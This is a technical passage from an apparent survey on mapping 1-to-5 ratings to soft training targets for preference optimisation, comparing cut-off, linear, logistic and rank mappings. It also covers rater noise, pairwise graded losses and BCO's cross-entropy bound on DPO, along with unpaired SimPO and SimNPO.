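Training fits the thresholds along with the scores, so nobody has to decide how far apart a 3 and a 4 are. A related loss breaks each rating into four yes-or-no questions (is it above 1, above 2, above 3, above 4?) and sums their binary cross-entropies.

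If all four thresholds in this second loss have the same value $\delta$, a rating of $r$ gives $r-1$ yes labels and $5-r$ no labels. The sum is then exactly four times the soft cross-entropy with $t = (r-1)/4$. Using the scale position as a target is therefore equivalent to ordinal regression with all thresholds equal.

### Five mappings compared

The table gives the target for each rating under five rules. The last two columns depend on data, so they use an invented dataset in which 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25% of responses are rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively.

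| Rating | Cut-off at 4 | Linear, $(r-1)/4$ | Logistic, centre 3, temperature 1 | Share of approving raters (invented) | Rank within the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

A cut-off turns the ratings into good and bad labels, as in BCO's experiments on HelpSteer2. This suits methods that accept only binary labels, but it discards information. With a cut-off between 3 and 4, a 4 gets the same target as a 5 and the opposite target from a 3. Raters also tend to use the upper half of a scale, so a cut-off at the midpoint can label nearly every response good.

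The linear map has no settings to choose. It spaces the targets equally, but the optimal scores are not equally spaced. With an offset of 0, going from a rating of 3 to 4 raises the optimal score from 0 to 1.10, and going from 4 to 5 raises it from 1.10 to infinity. Some researchers set the values by hand instead. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) maps five levels of agreement to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for a reinforcement learning method that needs numerical rewards.

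The logistic map makes the steps equal in the score. It has a centre $c$, the rating that counts as neutral, and a temperature $\tau$:

$$t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r-c}{\tau}\right), \qquad s^* = \delta + \frac{r-c}{\tau}$$

The formula for the optimal score $s^*$ follows because the logit is the inverse of the logistic function. With $\tau = 1$ and the log-ratio score at $\beta = 0.1$, each extra rating point adds 10 nats to the optimal log-probability. A very low temperature turns the targets into a hard cut-off at $c$, and a very high one moves every target towards 0.5. With $\delta = 0$, the optimal change in log-probability is $(r-c)/(\beta\tau)$, so halving the temperature has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$, and tuning both is partly redundant.

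Cross-entropy can treat a soft target as votes only if the target is the share of raters who approve of the response. One way to measure that share is to show each response to several people. Calibrating the scale once takes fewer judgments. Other people give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a sample of rated responses, and the approval share at each rating becomes the target for that rating. The same data can be used to check any other mapping from ratings to targets. If people approve of 90% of the responses with a target of 0.75, the target is too low as an approval probability.

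The share of raters who approve is a coarse measure when there are only a few raters. With three, it can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and a response that half of all users would like gets unanimous approval one time in eight. A common remedy is to add one imaginary approval and one imaginary disapproval, so $k$ approvals from $n$ raters give a target of $t = (k+1)/(n+2)$. Three approvals out of three become 0.8, and one thumbs-up from a single rater becomes 0.67.

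The rank of a response is the share of the dataset with a lower rating, plus half of the share with the same rating. A 4 gets only 0.55 in the table because most of this dataset has a 4 or a 5. Ranks always average 0.5, which keeps the targets balanced around an offset of 0, but they hide absolute quality. In a dataset of uniformly excellent responses, the lower-ranked half would still get targets at or below 0.5, and training would push most of those responses down. (Quantile rewards, a regression technique, rank a response among the reference model's own answers to the same prompt.)

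### Clipping the end points

The linear map gives the lowest and highest ratings targets of 0 and 1, for which no finite score is optimal. Clipping replaces these targets with $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. The value of $\varepsilon$ determines how far training pushes the best and worst responses. At $\beta = 0.1$ and with an offset of 0, moving the top target from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the optimal gain from 46 to 69 nats.

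Clipping also determines how much the optimal gain rises from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5. Under the linear map, the optimal gain for a 4 is 11 nats. With a clip at 0.99, the step from 4 to 5 adds 35 nats, over three times the step from 3 to 4. With a clip at 0.9, the two steps are equal because the logit of 0.9 is twice the logit of 0.75. The linear map clipped at 0.1 and 0.9 is therefore the same as a logistic map with a temperature of 0.91.

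In a short run the clip has little effect, because it barely changes the weights at the start of training.

Label smoothing instead shrinks every target towards 0.5, by setting $t' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)t$. It suits labels that are sometimes wrong. If one thumbs-up in ten is a misclick, and good and bad responses are equally common, a response with a thumbs-up has about a 0.9 probability of being good.

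### Leniency, drift and ties

All of these maps assume that a 4 means the same thing whoever gives it. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo rate the same responses from 1 to 7. Both rated about 80% of the responses above 4, but the people gave a large share of them a 7, while the model did so in fewer than 5% of cases. A linear map would therefore produce many targets of 1 from the human ratings and hardly any from the model's.

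Raters also disagree with one another. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's rating differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points on average. Under the linear map with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal gain is 0 nats for a rating of 4 on this scale, 7 for a 5 and 16 for a 6. A one-point disagreement, which is about average, can therefore remove the intended gain for a 5 or more than double it.

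Some of the variation is associated with the raters' demographic group. Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany use a five-point scale to rate responses to prompts about gender. Ratings differed between raters on 85% of the responses. In a regression that also included age, country, politics and ethnicity, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Changing the raters can therefore shift the targets for the same responses.

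A simple correction for leniency is to subtract each rater's average from their ratings, divide by the rater's spread, and feed the result into the logistic map with a centre of 0. A 4 then counts as slightly bad from a rater who averages 4.5 and as good from one who averages 3. This only works if the raters saw comparable responses. If one of them rated responses from a better model, the correction wrongly removes the difference in quality.

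Drift is the same problem over time. Raters get used to better models and become stricter, and developers rewrite guidelines and replace judge models with newer versions that rate differently. Developers can mix a fixed set of old responses into every new batch, measure how the ratings of those responses change, and adjust the centre and temperature to match.

Ties matter less here than in paired training, because two responses rated 4 get the same target and both stay in the data. But a tie may still hide a real difference, as the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference showed. Averaging ratings from several raters reveals some of these differences.

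With a cut-off, the order of averaging and mapping matters. Suppose three raters give a response 3, 3 and 5. Their average is 3.67, which is below a cut-off of 4, so the response is labelled bad. Applying the cut-off to each rating and then averaging gives a target of 0.33. With the linear map, both orders give 0.67.

Random noise is less harmful than bias because the loss is linear in the target. If a rater is sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh, but the errors in the target average to zero, the expected loss has the same minimum as with perfect targets. For pairs, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) proves that under cross-entropy, a fine and a coarse grading system have the same expected loss if both average to the true preference probability. Finer grades need less data, though. For a response with an approval probability of 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.46 for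 a single vote and 0.23 for the average of four votes.

A target near 0.5 can also come from annotators who all find the response mediocre or from a split in which half love it and half hate it, and the loss is the same in both cases. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) address the divided case for pairs by training several reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Their ensembles matched annotators' disagreements better than the best possible single reward model that always picks one winner. A soft target keeps the size of the disagreement but trains only one model for both groups.

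### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

Ratings of single responses can disagree with direct comparisons about which response is better, though the two should match. Bansal and colleagues tested this on responses that Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, wrote to 5,200 instructions. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated responses one at a time, and separately picked the better of two or called them equal. The ratings implied a different result from the direct comparison in 58% of 500 comparisons by people and 59.4% of 42,000 by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

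The inconsistency is less serious than it looks from these figures. A pair counts as inconsistent if the ratings tie and the comparison does not, and ties are bound to be common when most ratings fall in the upper half of a seven-point scale. People also agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, so much of the inconsistency may be ordinary noise. It was concentrated in pairs whose responses the annotators saw as close in quality. But noise doesn't explain all of it, since in some cases people rated the denser response higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw both.

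The evaluation format also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on the AI ratings and another on the AI comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several Alpaca responses. When people compared the picks with reference answers, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate above plain Alpaca's by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model. A win rate from direct comparisons may therefore slightly favour training on comparisons over training on ratings.

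Alpaca and GPT-3.5-Turbo are weak by current standards, so the exact rates are little guide to today's judges. But the later human data in HelpSteer2-Preference had the same kind of mismatch.

### Noise in judge scores

UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, and many later experiments treat them as correct. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked the pairs in five public datasets with a separate reward model built on Llama 3. In UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and two general-purpose datasets, the reward model gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. A second reward model led to similar conclusions.

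The reward model makes mistakes too, so its disagreement with 20 to 30% of the labels doesn't mean that all of those labels are wrong. If the labels and the reward model were equally accurate and erred independently, agreement of 70 to 80% would mean that each was wrong 11 to 18% of the time. Many of the disputed pairs may also have no right answer. In HelpSteer, the reward model mostly gave the two responses similar scores.

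Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset from pairs where the labels and the reward model agreed. It was 30% smaller than the best original dataset, and a Llama model trained on it with DPO averaged 56.0% across 14 benchmarks, compared with 54.0% when trained on that original. But they also selected for well-written prompts and a good mix of tasks, and found that no single filter was enough, so the gain is only partial evidence that label noise had hurt the models' performance.

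Noise of this size is a reason to avoid targets very close to 0 or 1 for single ratings. Developers sometimes run a judge model several times on the same response and average the scores. This averages out the judge's randomness but not its biases, which affect every run. A judge rating a response "good" in nine runs out of ten doesn't mean that nine in ten users would agree.

### An experiment on scale detail

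Ali and colleagues tested whether finer ratings lead to better training. They took 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses on a five-point scale and made two coarser copies. One had three levels (disagree, neutral, agree), and the other had only agree and disagree, with the neutral ratings dropped. They trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 1.

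| Scale | Change in toxicity against the untrained model |
|---|---|
| 5-point | −0.242 |
| 3-point | −0.225 |
| Binary | −0.198 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22% more than the binary one (p = 0.014). The researchers call its advantage over the three-point scale marginal.

This result is fairly clean evidence about the effect of a finer rating scale, but it doesn't test unpaired losses or soft targets. The models were trained with DPO, so the ratings sorted responses into chosen and rejected, and the standard DPO loss uses only that order. A finer scale could help only by changing which pairs exist and which response in each is chosen. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" turns some clear pairs into ties, and dropping the neutral ratings removes more data, so the binary version may have done worse simply because it had fewer usable pairs. Raters also never used the coarser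 scales, and might have answered differently if they had.

The same study also compared ways of combining several people's ratings of a response. Averaging the ratings gave a reduction of 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating separately (0.242), while taking the majority's rating gave only 0.158. Averaging and majority voting both leave one label per response, so the number of labels can't explain the gap between them, but the average keeps some information about how divided the raters were. This comparison also used DPO, but it suggests that it's better to preserve disagreement in the training labels.

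### Graded labels within pairs

Grades and pairing are separate choices. A developer with rated pairs can keep the rating gap and still train on comparisons, where the partition term cancels. The most direct way is to put a soft target $p$ on the difference $h = s_w - s_l$ between the two log-ratio scores:

$$-\,p\log\sigma(h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-h)$$

With $p = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. Developers have often set $p$ by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues give the example of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for responses that are significantly, plainly, slightly or negligibly better. They object that such values aren't based on a model of how people choose grades, and that developers have to retune them whenever the scale changes. Their reward models, which used thresholds learned from the data, performed as well as or better than those with hand-set values.

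*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) computes the target from the rating gap $m$ as $p = \sigma(\gamma m)$, where $\gamma$ is a tuned constant. The loss is then lowest at $h = \gamma m$, so $h$ should end up three times as large for a pair rated 8 and 5 as for one rated 8 and 7. The logistic map for single responses produces the same differences if its temperature is $1/\gamma$. With the right ratings, the paired and unpaired versions have the same target gaps, but only the unpaired version also fixes the level of each score.

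*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines $p$ as the share of raters who prefer the first response and puts it inside the logistic function:

$$-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,h\big)$$

When raters split evenly, the factor $2p-1$ is zero and the pair has no effect. Any other pair keeps pushing the scores apart indefinitely, but more slowly when raters are more divided.

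*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) introduces DPO with an offset (ODPO), which uses a margin as SimPO does but sets it separately for each pair. ODPO subtracts the margin $\Delta$ from $h$ in the DPO loss. In the main experiments, $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the rating gap, so a gap of one point gives a margin of 0 and the loss is the same as plain DPO. This $\Delta$ is a margin between two responses, not the neutral point $\delta$ of the single-response loss.

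The weights at the start of training show how differently these methods treat the same pairs. The table uses $\gamma = 0.5$ and the same values of $p$ for the geometric loss:

| Loss | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 6 | Optimal difference $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $0.5\beta$ | $0.5\beta$ | $0.5\beta$ | no limit |
| Margin matching | $0.12\beta$ | $0.32\beta$ | $0.45\beta$ | 0.5, 1.5 and 3 |
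| Geometric averaging | $0.12\beta$ | $0.32\beta$ | $0.45\beta$ | no limit |
| ODPO | $0.5\beta$ | $0.75\beta$ | $0.86\beta$ | no limit |

Margin matching and geometric averaging start out the same but diverge later in training. Compared with DPO, both weaken the training signal from every pair, especially close pairs, whereas ODPO strengthens the signal from clear ones.

All three report gains over DPO. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, and it scored 7.53 on MT-Bench with margin matching and 7.40 with DPO. When they trained it on Reddit answers rated by users' votes, the scores were 7.23 and 6.49, so DPO left the model worse than before preference training (6.84). Votes are noisy, so soft targets may have helped by limiting how far any one pair could move the model.

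The evidence for ODPO from human ratings is weaker. Amini and colleagues used ODPO to train a summariser on pairs of summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7, and compared it with DPO on 100 posts at five sampling temperatures. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. With 100 posts the margin of error is about 10 points, and only the 62% result differs from an even split by more than that.

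The paper on geometric averaging also argues against soft cross-entropy itself. In its tests with preference labels from a language model, ordinary soft targets did poorly when most labels were only moderately confident, and geometric averaging did better. The paper's explanation is that soft cross-entropy fits the raters' preferences accurately, while a good text generator should favour the best responses. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the policy trained with soft targets still peaked at a common action with a low reward, while DPO and geometric averaging moved towards high rewards.

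That objection would apply to single-response targets too, since they also have finite optima. But in the toy problem the soft targets recovered the rewards accurately, and the policy stayed near the data because it was penalised for leaving them. A smaller $\beta$ would also have moved it towards high rewards. Kim and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ on validation data and found that the same kind of loss beat DPO, so the disagreement may depend on how far apart the targets allow the scores to be. These comparisons date from 2024. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that careful tuning removes most gaps between paired methods, which is a reason to expect smaller differences than the papers report.

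## How the single-response loss relates to DPO and SimPO

The partition term cancels in paired training but remains with single labels. The loss then has to compare each score with a neutral point whose correct value differs from prompt to prompt.

### The partition term and the correct offset

Under ULMA's assumption that a rater approves of a response with probability $\sigma(r(x,y))$, the correct offset for the log-ratio score is

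$$\delta = -\beta\log Z(x)$$

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) also describes the partition function as an offset that calibrates the rewards. Log-ratio scores equal rewards only when $Z(x)$ is 1, so setting the offset to zero means assuming that $Z(x)$ is 1 for every prompt.

A small case shows what goes wrong. The reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and raters give both a 4 out of 5. The linear map turns each rating into a target of 0.75, which corresponds to a reward of $\log 3$, or 1.10. Since both responses have the same reward, the partition term is also 1.10, whatever the value of $\beta$. The correct offset is therefore −1.10, and the optimal score is

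$$s^* = \delta + \text{logit}(0.75) = -1.10 + 1.10 = 0$$

Neither response's probability should change, because neither response is better than the other. With an offset of zero, however, both start with a weight of $0.25\beta$, and the loss pushes both probabilities up. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss would reach its minimum only if each response became 59,000 times as probable, but each probability can at most double.

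If both responses are in the same batch, their updates cancel, because one can gain probability only if the other loses it. But a dataset of single-response labels may contain only one of them. Training then moves all the probability to that response, even though the other is just as good. A real model has many other possible responses, so the labelled ones can all gain probability while unlabelled responses of the same quality lose it.

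### One offset for every prompt

Suppose that on an easy prompt, raters approve of answer A 90% of the time and answer B 75% of the time. On a hard prompt, they approve of answer C 25% of the time and answer D 10% of the time. The reference model again gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Answer | Approval | Reward | Optimal change in log-probability (nats) | Weight at the start with $\delta = 0$ |
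|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (easy) | 0.90 | 2.20 | +0.7 | $0.40\beta$ |
| B (easy) | 0.75 | 1.10 | −10.3 | $0.25\beta$ |
| C (hard) | 0.25 | −1.10 | +0.7 | $-0.25\beta$ |
| D (hard) | 0.10 | −2.20 | −10.3 | $-0.40\beta$ |

The optimum is the same for both prompts, with nearly all the probability on the better answer. But training with an offset of zero raises the probability of B, the worse of the two good answers, and lowers the probability of C, the better of the two bad ones. If A and B both appear in the data, the stronger push on A outweighs the push on B. In a log with one response per prompt, B can appear without A, and then nothing counteracts the push on B.

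No other shared offset fixes both prompts. At the start, B moves down only if the predicted approval $\sigma(-\delta)$ is above 0.75, which requires an offset $\delta$ below −1.10, and C moves up only if it is below 0.25, which requires $\delta$ above 1.10. The correct offsets are −2.13 for the easy prompt and 1.17 for the hard one.

Using the average reward for each prompt wouldn't give the exact answer either. The partition term lies between the average reward of the reference model's responses and the highest reward among them. It approaches the average when $\beta$ is large and the maximum when $\beta$ is small. On the easy prompt, the average is 1.65 and the maximum is 2.20, and the partition term is 2.13 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 1.66 at $\beta = 10$. With a small $\beta$, a response should gain probability only if it is close to the best the reference model can produce. Some regression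 methods estimate or learn a baseline for each prompt.

Errors in the offset also matter more when $\beta$ is small, because the optimal log-probability changes by the error divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, an offset that is wrong by 1 moves the optimal log-probability by 10 nats.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this kind of prompt-level difference explains why losses that compare two responses did better in their experiments. A loss that scores each response separately can shift all the scores for a prompt up or down together, and they argue that this takes up capacity the model could use to tell similar responses apart. A pairwise loss has no gradient in that direction. They support the idea with small controlled experiments and measurements on real data, but still call it a hypothesis.

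Cancelling the partition term has its own drawback, which Im and colleagues illustrate with three responses. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only training pair prefers B to A. DPO's loss depends on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so it is the same whether the trained model gives B and A probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 or 0.15 and 0.2. In the second case, C has a probability of 0.65 even though nobody has rated it. Single-response labels, by contrast, constrain the level of each score, which would be an advantage if the offset were correct.

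### Cross-entropy as an upper bound on DPO

Despite these problems, the single-response loss is closely related mathematically to DPO. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) proved in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that cross-entropy on good and bad labels is always larger than the DPO loss on the same responses. Their method, BCO, builds on this result.

Take a good response with score $s_w$ and a bad response to the same prompt with score $s_l$. Let $a = s_w$ and $b = -s_l$. With an offset of zero, the two cross-entropy losses add up to

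$$-\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(b) = \log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})\big]$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-a} + e^{-b} + e^{-(a+b)}$$

The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)$, which equals $\log(1+e^{-(a+b)})$. The cross-entropy also has the positive terms $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$ inside its logarithm, so it is larger than the DPO loss. Averaging over many pairs preserves the inequality.

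The 2024 version of the paper misprints this step by placing the additional terms outside the logarithm. As printed, the line would reverse the inequality. The June 2025 version corrects the error.

The two losses also give identical updates on paired data until the scores move from their starting value of 0. While the scores are 0, both losses give the good response a weight of $0.5\beta$ and the bad one a weight of $-0.5\beta$.

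### The reward shift

The gap between the two losses depends on the error term, $e^{-s_w} + e^{s_l}$. Subtracting the same offset from both scores leaves the DPO loss unchanged, because the offset cancels in the difference. It does change the cross-entropy, and the error term becomes

$$e^{-(s_w-\delta)} + e^{s_l-\delta}$$

The product of these two terms is $e^{-(s_w - s_l)}$, which doesn't depend on $\delta$. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting $s_w - \delta = \delta - s_l$ gives the best offset, which is the midpoint of the two scores:

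$$\delta = \frac{s_w + s_l}{2}$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1. The three losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{DPO:}\quad & \log(1+e^{-1}) = 0.313\\
\text{cross-entropy, } \delta = 0\text{:}\quad & \log(1+e^{-2}) + \log(1+e^{1}) = 1.440\\
\text{cross-entropy, } \delta = 1.5\text{:}\quad & 2\log(1+e^{-0.5}) = 0.948
\end{aligned}$$

Most of the unshifted loss, 1.313 of the 1.440, comes from the rejected response. Its score of 1 is lower than the chosen response's score but still too high for a bad response when 0 is neutral. The shift removes about two-fifths of the gap to DPO.

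Putting the midpoint into the cross-entropy formula shows what remains. With $h = s_w - s_l$, both responses are $h/2$ from the offset, on opposite sides, and the loss becomes

$$-2\log\sigma(h/2)$$

This is twice the DPO loss with $\beta$ halved. So if every pair had its own midpoint, the shifted cross-entropy would be an ordinary pairwise loss. The gradients on the good and bad responses' scores would be equal and opposite, so the loss would not tend to move a prompt's scores up or down together.

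But computing a separate midpoint for each pair requires pairs. Jung and colleagues use one offset for the whole dataset, halfway between the average score of the thumbs-up responses and the average score of the thumbs-down responses. These averages change throughout training and are noisy in a small batch, so BCO tracks the midpoint with an exponential moving average. If $m$ is the midpoint in the latest batch and $\rho$ is a number slightly below 1, the update is

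$$\delta \leftarrow \rho\,\delta + (1-\rho)\,m$$

A shared offset corrects for scores that drift together. Such drift is normal because the average log-ratio score over the reference model's own responses is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which falls below zero as soon as the models differ. Jung and colleagues point out that after supervised fine-tuning on the same data, the labelled responses resemble the reference model's own, so their average score falls in roughly the same way. With a fixed offset of zero, the loss penalizes this fall and so keeps the model near the reference, whereas a moving offset allows the scores to fall.

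Their measurements fit this explanation. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, the error term stayed lower with the shift than without it. Plain cross-entropy ended with a small KL divergence from the reference model, while BCO reached about the same divergence as DPO. The average length of the outputs had the same pattern, at 326 tokens for DPO, 333 for BCO and 283 for plain cross-entropy. BCO also had clearly higher win rates than plain cross-entropy, though its longer answers may account for some of that gain because judges tend to favour length. (KTO uses another neutral point, based on an estimate of the KL divergence.)

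A shared offset can't correct differences between prompts. Suppose the good and bad responses score 2 and 1 in one pair, and −1 and −2 in another. The midpoints are 1.5 and −1.5, which average to zero, so the shared offset does nothing and both pairs keep a loss of 1.440. In the higher-scoring pair, cross-entropy gives the good response a weight of $0.12\beta$ and the bad one $-0.73\beta$, so both scores tend to fall. In the other pair, the weights are $0.73\beta$ and $-0.12\beta$, so both scores tend to rise. DPO gives all four responses weights of magnitude $0.27\beta$.

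### Limits of the bound

Minimising an upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower DPO loss, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. The two losses can move in opposite directions. If training changes the scores in the earlier example from 2 and 1 to 0.4 and −0.4, the model fits the separate labels better overall, and the cross-entropy with a zero offset falls from 1.440 to 1.026. But the difference between the scores shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so the DPO loss rises from 0.313 to 0.371.

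The bound guarantees a low DPO loss when the cross-entropy is very small. For example, if the cross-entropy on a pair is 0.1, the DPO loss must be below 0.1. Real training rarely reaches a cross-entropy that low, because it starts at 1.386 per pair and people's labels conflict.

The looser loss in a bound of this form can perform worse in practice, as it did in a comparison of ORPO and ASFT. *Odds Ratio Preference Optimization* (ORPO) scores a response by its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and compares the scores of two responses. *ASFT* (2024) instead trains on each response's absolute likelihood, without a reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues proved that ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback with each loss. Without tuning $\beta$, the length-controlled win rate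 was 24.1% for ORPO and 16.4% for ASFT. In a related set-up, tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 8.3 points and ORPO's by 3.5, so some of the gap came from a poor setting of $\beta$.

The theorem also assumes that the good and bad responses come from the same prompts. The cross-entropy is a sum of separate terms, so a developer can compute it without knowing which responses form pairs. But if users approve mostly of writing answers and disapprove mostly of coding answers, the good and bad responses come from different prompts, and the cross-entropy no longer bounds any DPO loss. BCO reweights the thumbs-down examples to reduce this mismatch.

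Jung and colleagues prove the result for good and bad labels only. A partial extension to soft targets follows by applying the same inequality twice. If the two responses in a pair have targets of $t$ and $1-t$, their soft cross-entropy losses add up to more than the soft pairwise loss

$$-\,t\log\sigma(h) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-h)$$

Under the linear map, this covers a response rated 4 paired with one rated 2, whose targets are 0.75 and 0.25, but not a 5 paired with a 4. Both targets in the second pair are above 0.5, so with a zero offset the loss pushes both responses up at the start, and its connection to the pairwise loss is much weaker.

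### SimPO's score with a single label

SimPO's length-normalised score can be used in the same loss. BCO's inequality holds for any two numbers, so it still links this loss to the paired version. If SimPO's margin $\gamma$ is split between the two responses, with an offset of $\delta + \gamma/2$ for good ones and $\delta - \gamma/2$ for bad ones, the two cross-entropy losses add up to more than the SimPO loss. This result comes from derivation rather than experiment, as do the other properties of the unpaired form below unless an experiment is named.

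The offset matters far more here than with the log-ratio score, because a length-normalised score is never positive. With an offset of zero, the predicted approval can't exceed 0.5, so the loss pushes up the score of every response with a target of 0.5 or more throughout training. Ratings of 3 out of 5 and 5 out of 5 then differ only in how strongly the loss pushes the score up.

A negative offset raises the limit on predicted approval to $\sigma(-\delta)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and a typical response has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token, which gives it a score of −1.6. Setting $\delta$ to −1.6 makes the predicted approval of a typical response 0.5 and raises the limit to $\sigma(1.6) \approx 0.83$. The loss then has a finite optimum for a target of 0.75 but not for 0.9.

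Reaching that optimum would also require a large increase in the response's probability. A target of 0.75 requires a score of −0.5, or an average log-probability of −0.25, so the typical token probability would have to rise from 0.45 to 0.78. For a 200-token response, the total log-probability would rise by 110 nats, ten times the increase needed for the same target with a log-ratio score at $\beta = 0.1$. The usual SimPO setting of $\beta = 2$ is much weaker than it looks because SimPO divides by length, which means the total log-probability of a 200-token response is multiplied by only 0.01.

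The typical log-probability per token also varies by prompt. Code that follows a fixed template might average −0.1, while a good poem might average −1.5 because many different words could come next. At $\beta = 2$, their scores are −0.2 and −3. With the shared offset of −1.6, the code starts with a predicted approval of 0.80 and the poem with 0.20. If raters give both a 4, for a target of 0.75, the loss lowers the code's probability slightly and raises the poem's strongly, even though the raters liked them equally.

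Meng and colleagues found that longer responses tended to have higher average log-probabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.34 after SimPO training and a similar value before it. In single-response training with a shared offset, longer responses would therefore tend to start with a higher predicted approval. This matters less in paired training because the loss compares two responses to the same prompt, although their lengths can still differ.

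One remedy is to give each response its own offset, equal to its length-normalised score before training. Then

$$s - \delta = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Every response now starts at a predicted approval of 0.5, as with the log-ratio score. But this requires the reference model again, at least for one pass over the data before training, and avoiding it was one of SimPO's main attractions. The partition term is also still missing.

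### Experiments close to an unpaired SimPO

The closest published test on good and bad responses comes from an appendix to Gorbatovski and colleagues' study. They used the score from AlphaPO, a later method that generalises SimPO's score with a parameter $\alpha$:

$$s_\alpha = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big(1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{-\alpha/|y|}\Big)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this score becomes SimPO's. The score was used in a pairwise loss and in separate cross-entropy terms with no offset. Qwen 2.5 models were trained on pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

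| Training | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| AlphaPO score, separate terms | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| AlphaPO score, pairwise | 29.5% | 31.6% |
| SimPO | 28.9% | 31.5% |

The separate terms worked well although the score is never positive. With hard labels, the limit on predicted approval does little harm because a target of 1 only raises a response's score. The pairwise version was clearly better with the larger model and about equal with the smaller one. These results support using a reference-free score without pairwise comparisons, but not SimPO's score in particular. The best $\alpha$ for the separate terms was 1 for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger one. Every prompt had both a good and a bad response, so the main difficulty of single labels did not arise.

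*SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two responses in another way. Its loss is $-p_w + p_l$, where each $p$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. It has no offset, no $\beta$ and no reference model. Xiao and colleagues trained it on pairs and report gains of up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 over earlier methods. Because the loss has separate terms, it could run on single labels, but soft targets would lose much of their meaning. Weighting the two terms by $t$ and $1-t$ gives $(1-2t)\,p$, so a target of 0.75 would push $p$ up half as strongly as a target of 1, with no point at which the push stops.

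*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies SimPO's score to single responses for unlearning, which aims to remove particular texts or facts from a trained model. Its method, SimNPO, treats each text to forget as a rejected response with no chosen partner, so it uses only negative labels. Apart from a constant factor, SimNPO's loss is the unpaired SimPO loss with a target of 0 and an offset of $-\gamma$. The paper combines this loss with ordinary training on data that the model should keep.

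Fan and colleagues compared SimNPO with NPO, an earlier method that applies the same one-sided loss to the log-ratio score. Under NPO, every text has the same weight at the start of training because all log-ratios are zero. SimNPO gives more weight to texts that the model has memorised well. With $\beta = 2$ and no margin, a text with an average log-probability of −0.05 per token has a predicted approval of 0.48, while one with an average of −2 has 0.02. Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO removed unwanted data more effectively than NPO on a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors.

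This doesn't carry over easily to ratings. In unlearning, differences in typical score are useful because a high probability means that the model has more to forget. With approval labels, those differences mostly reflect how predictable the text is. Dropping the reference model also has a drawback. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often moved far from the original model and became much less useful in general, even when they were also trained on data to retain. It notes that $\gamma$ is often 0 in practice, so the offset is usually zero too.

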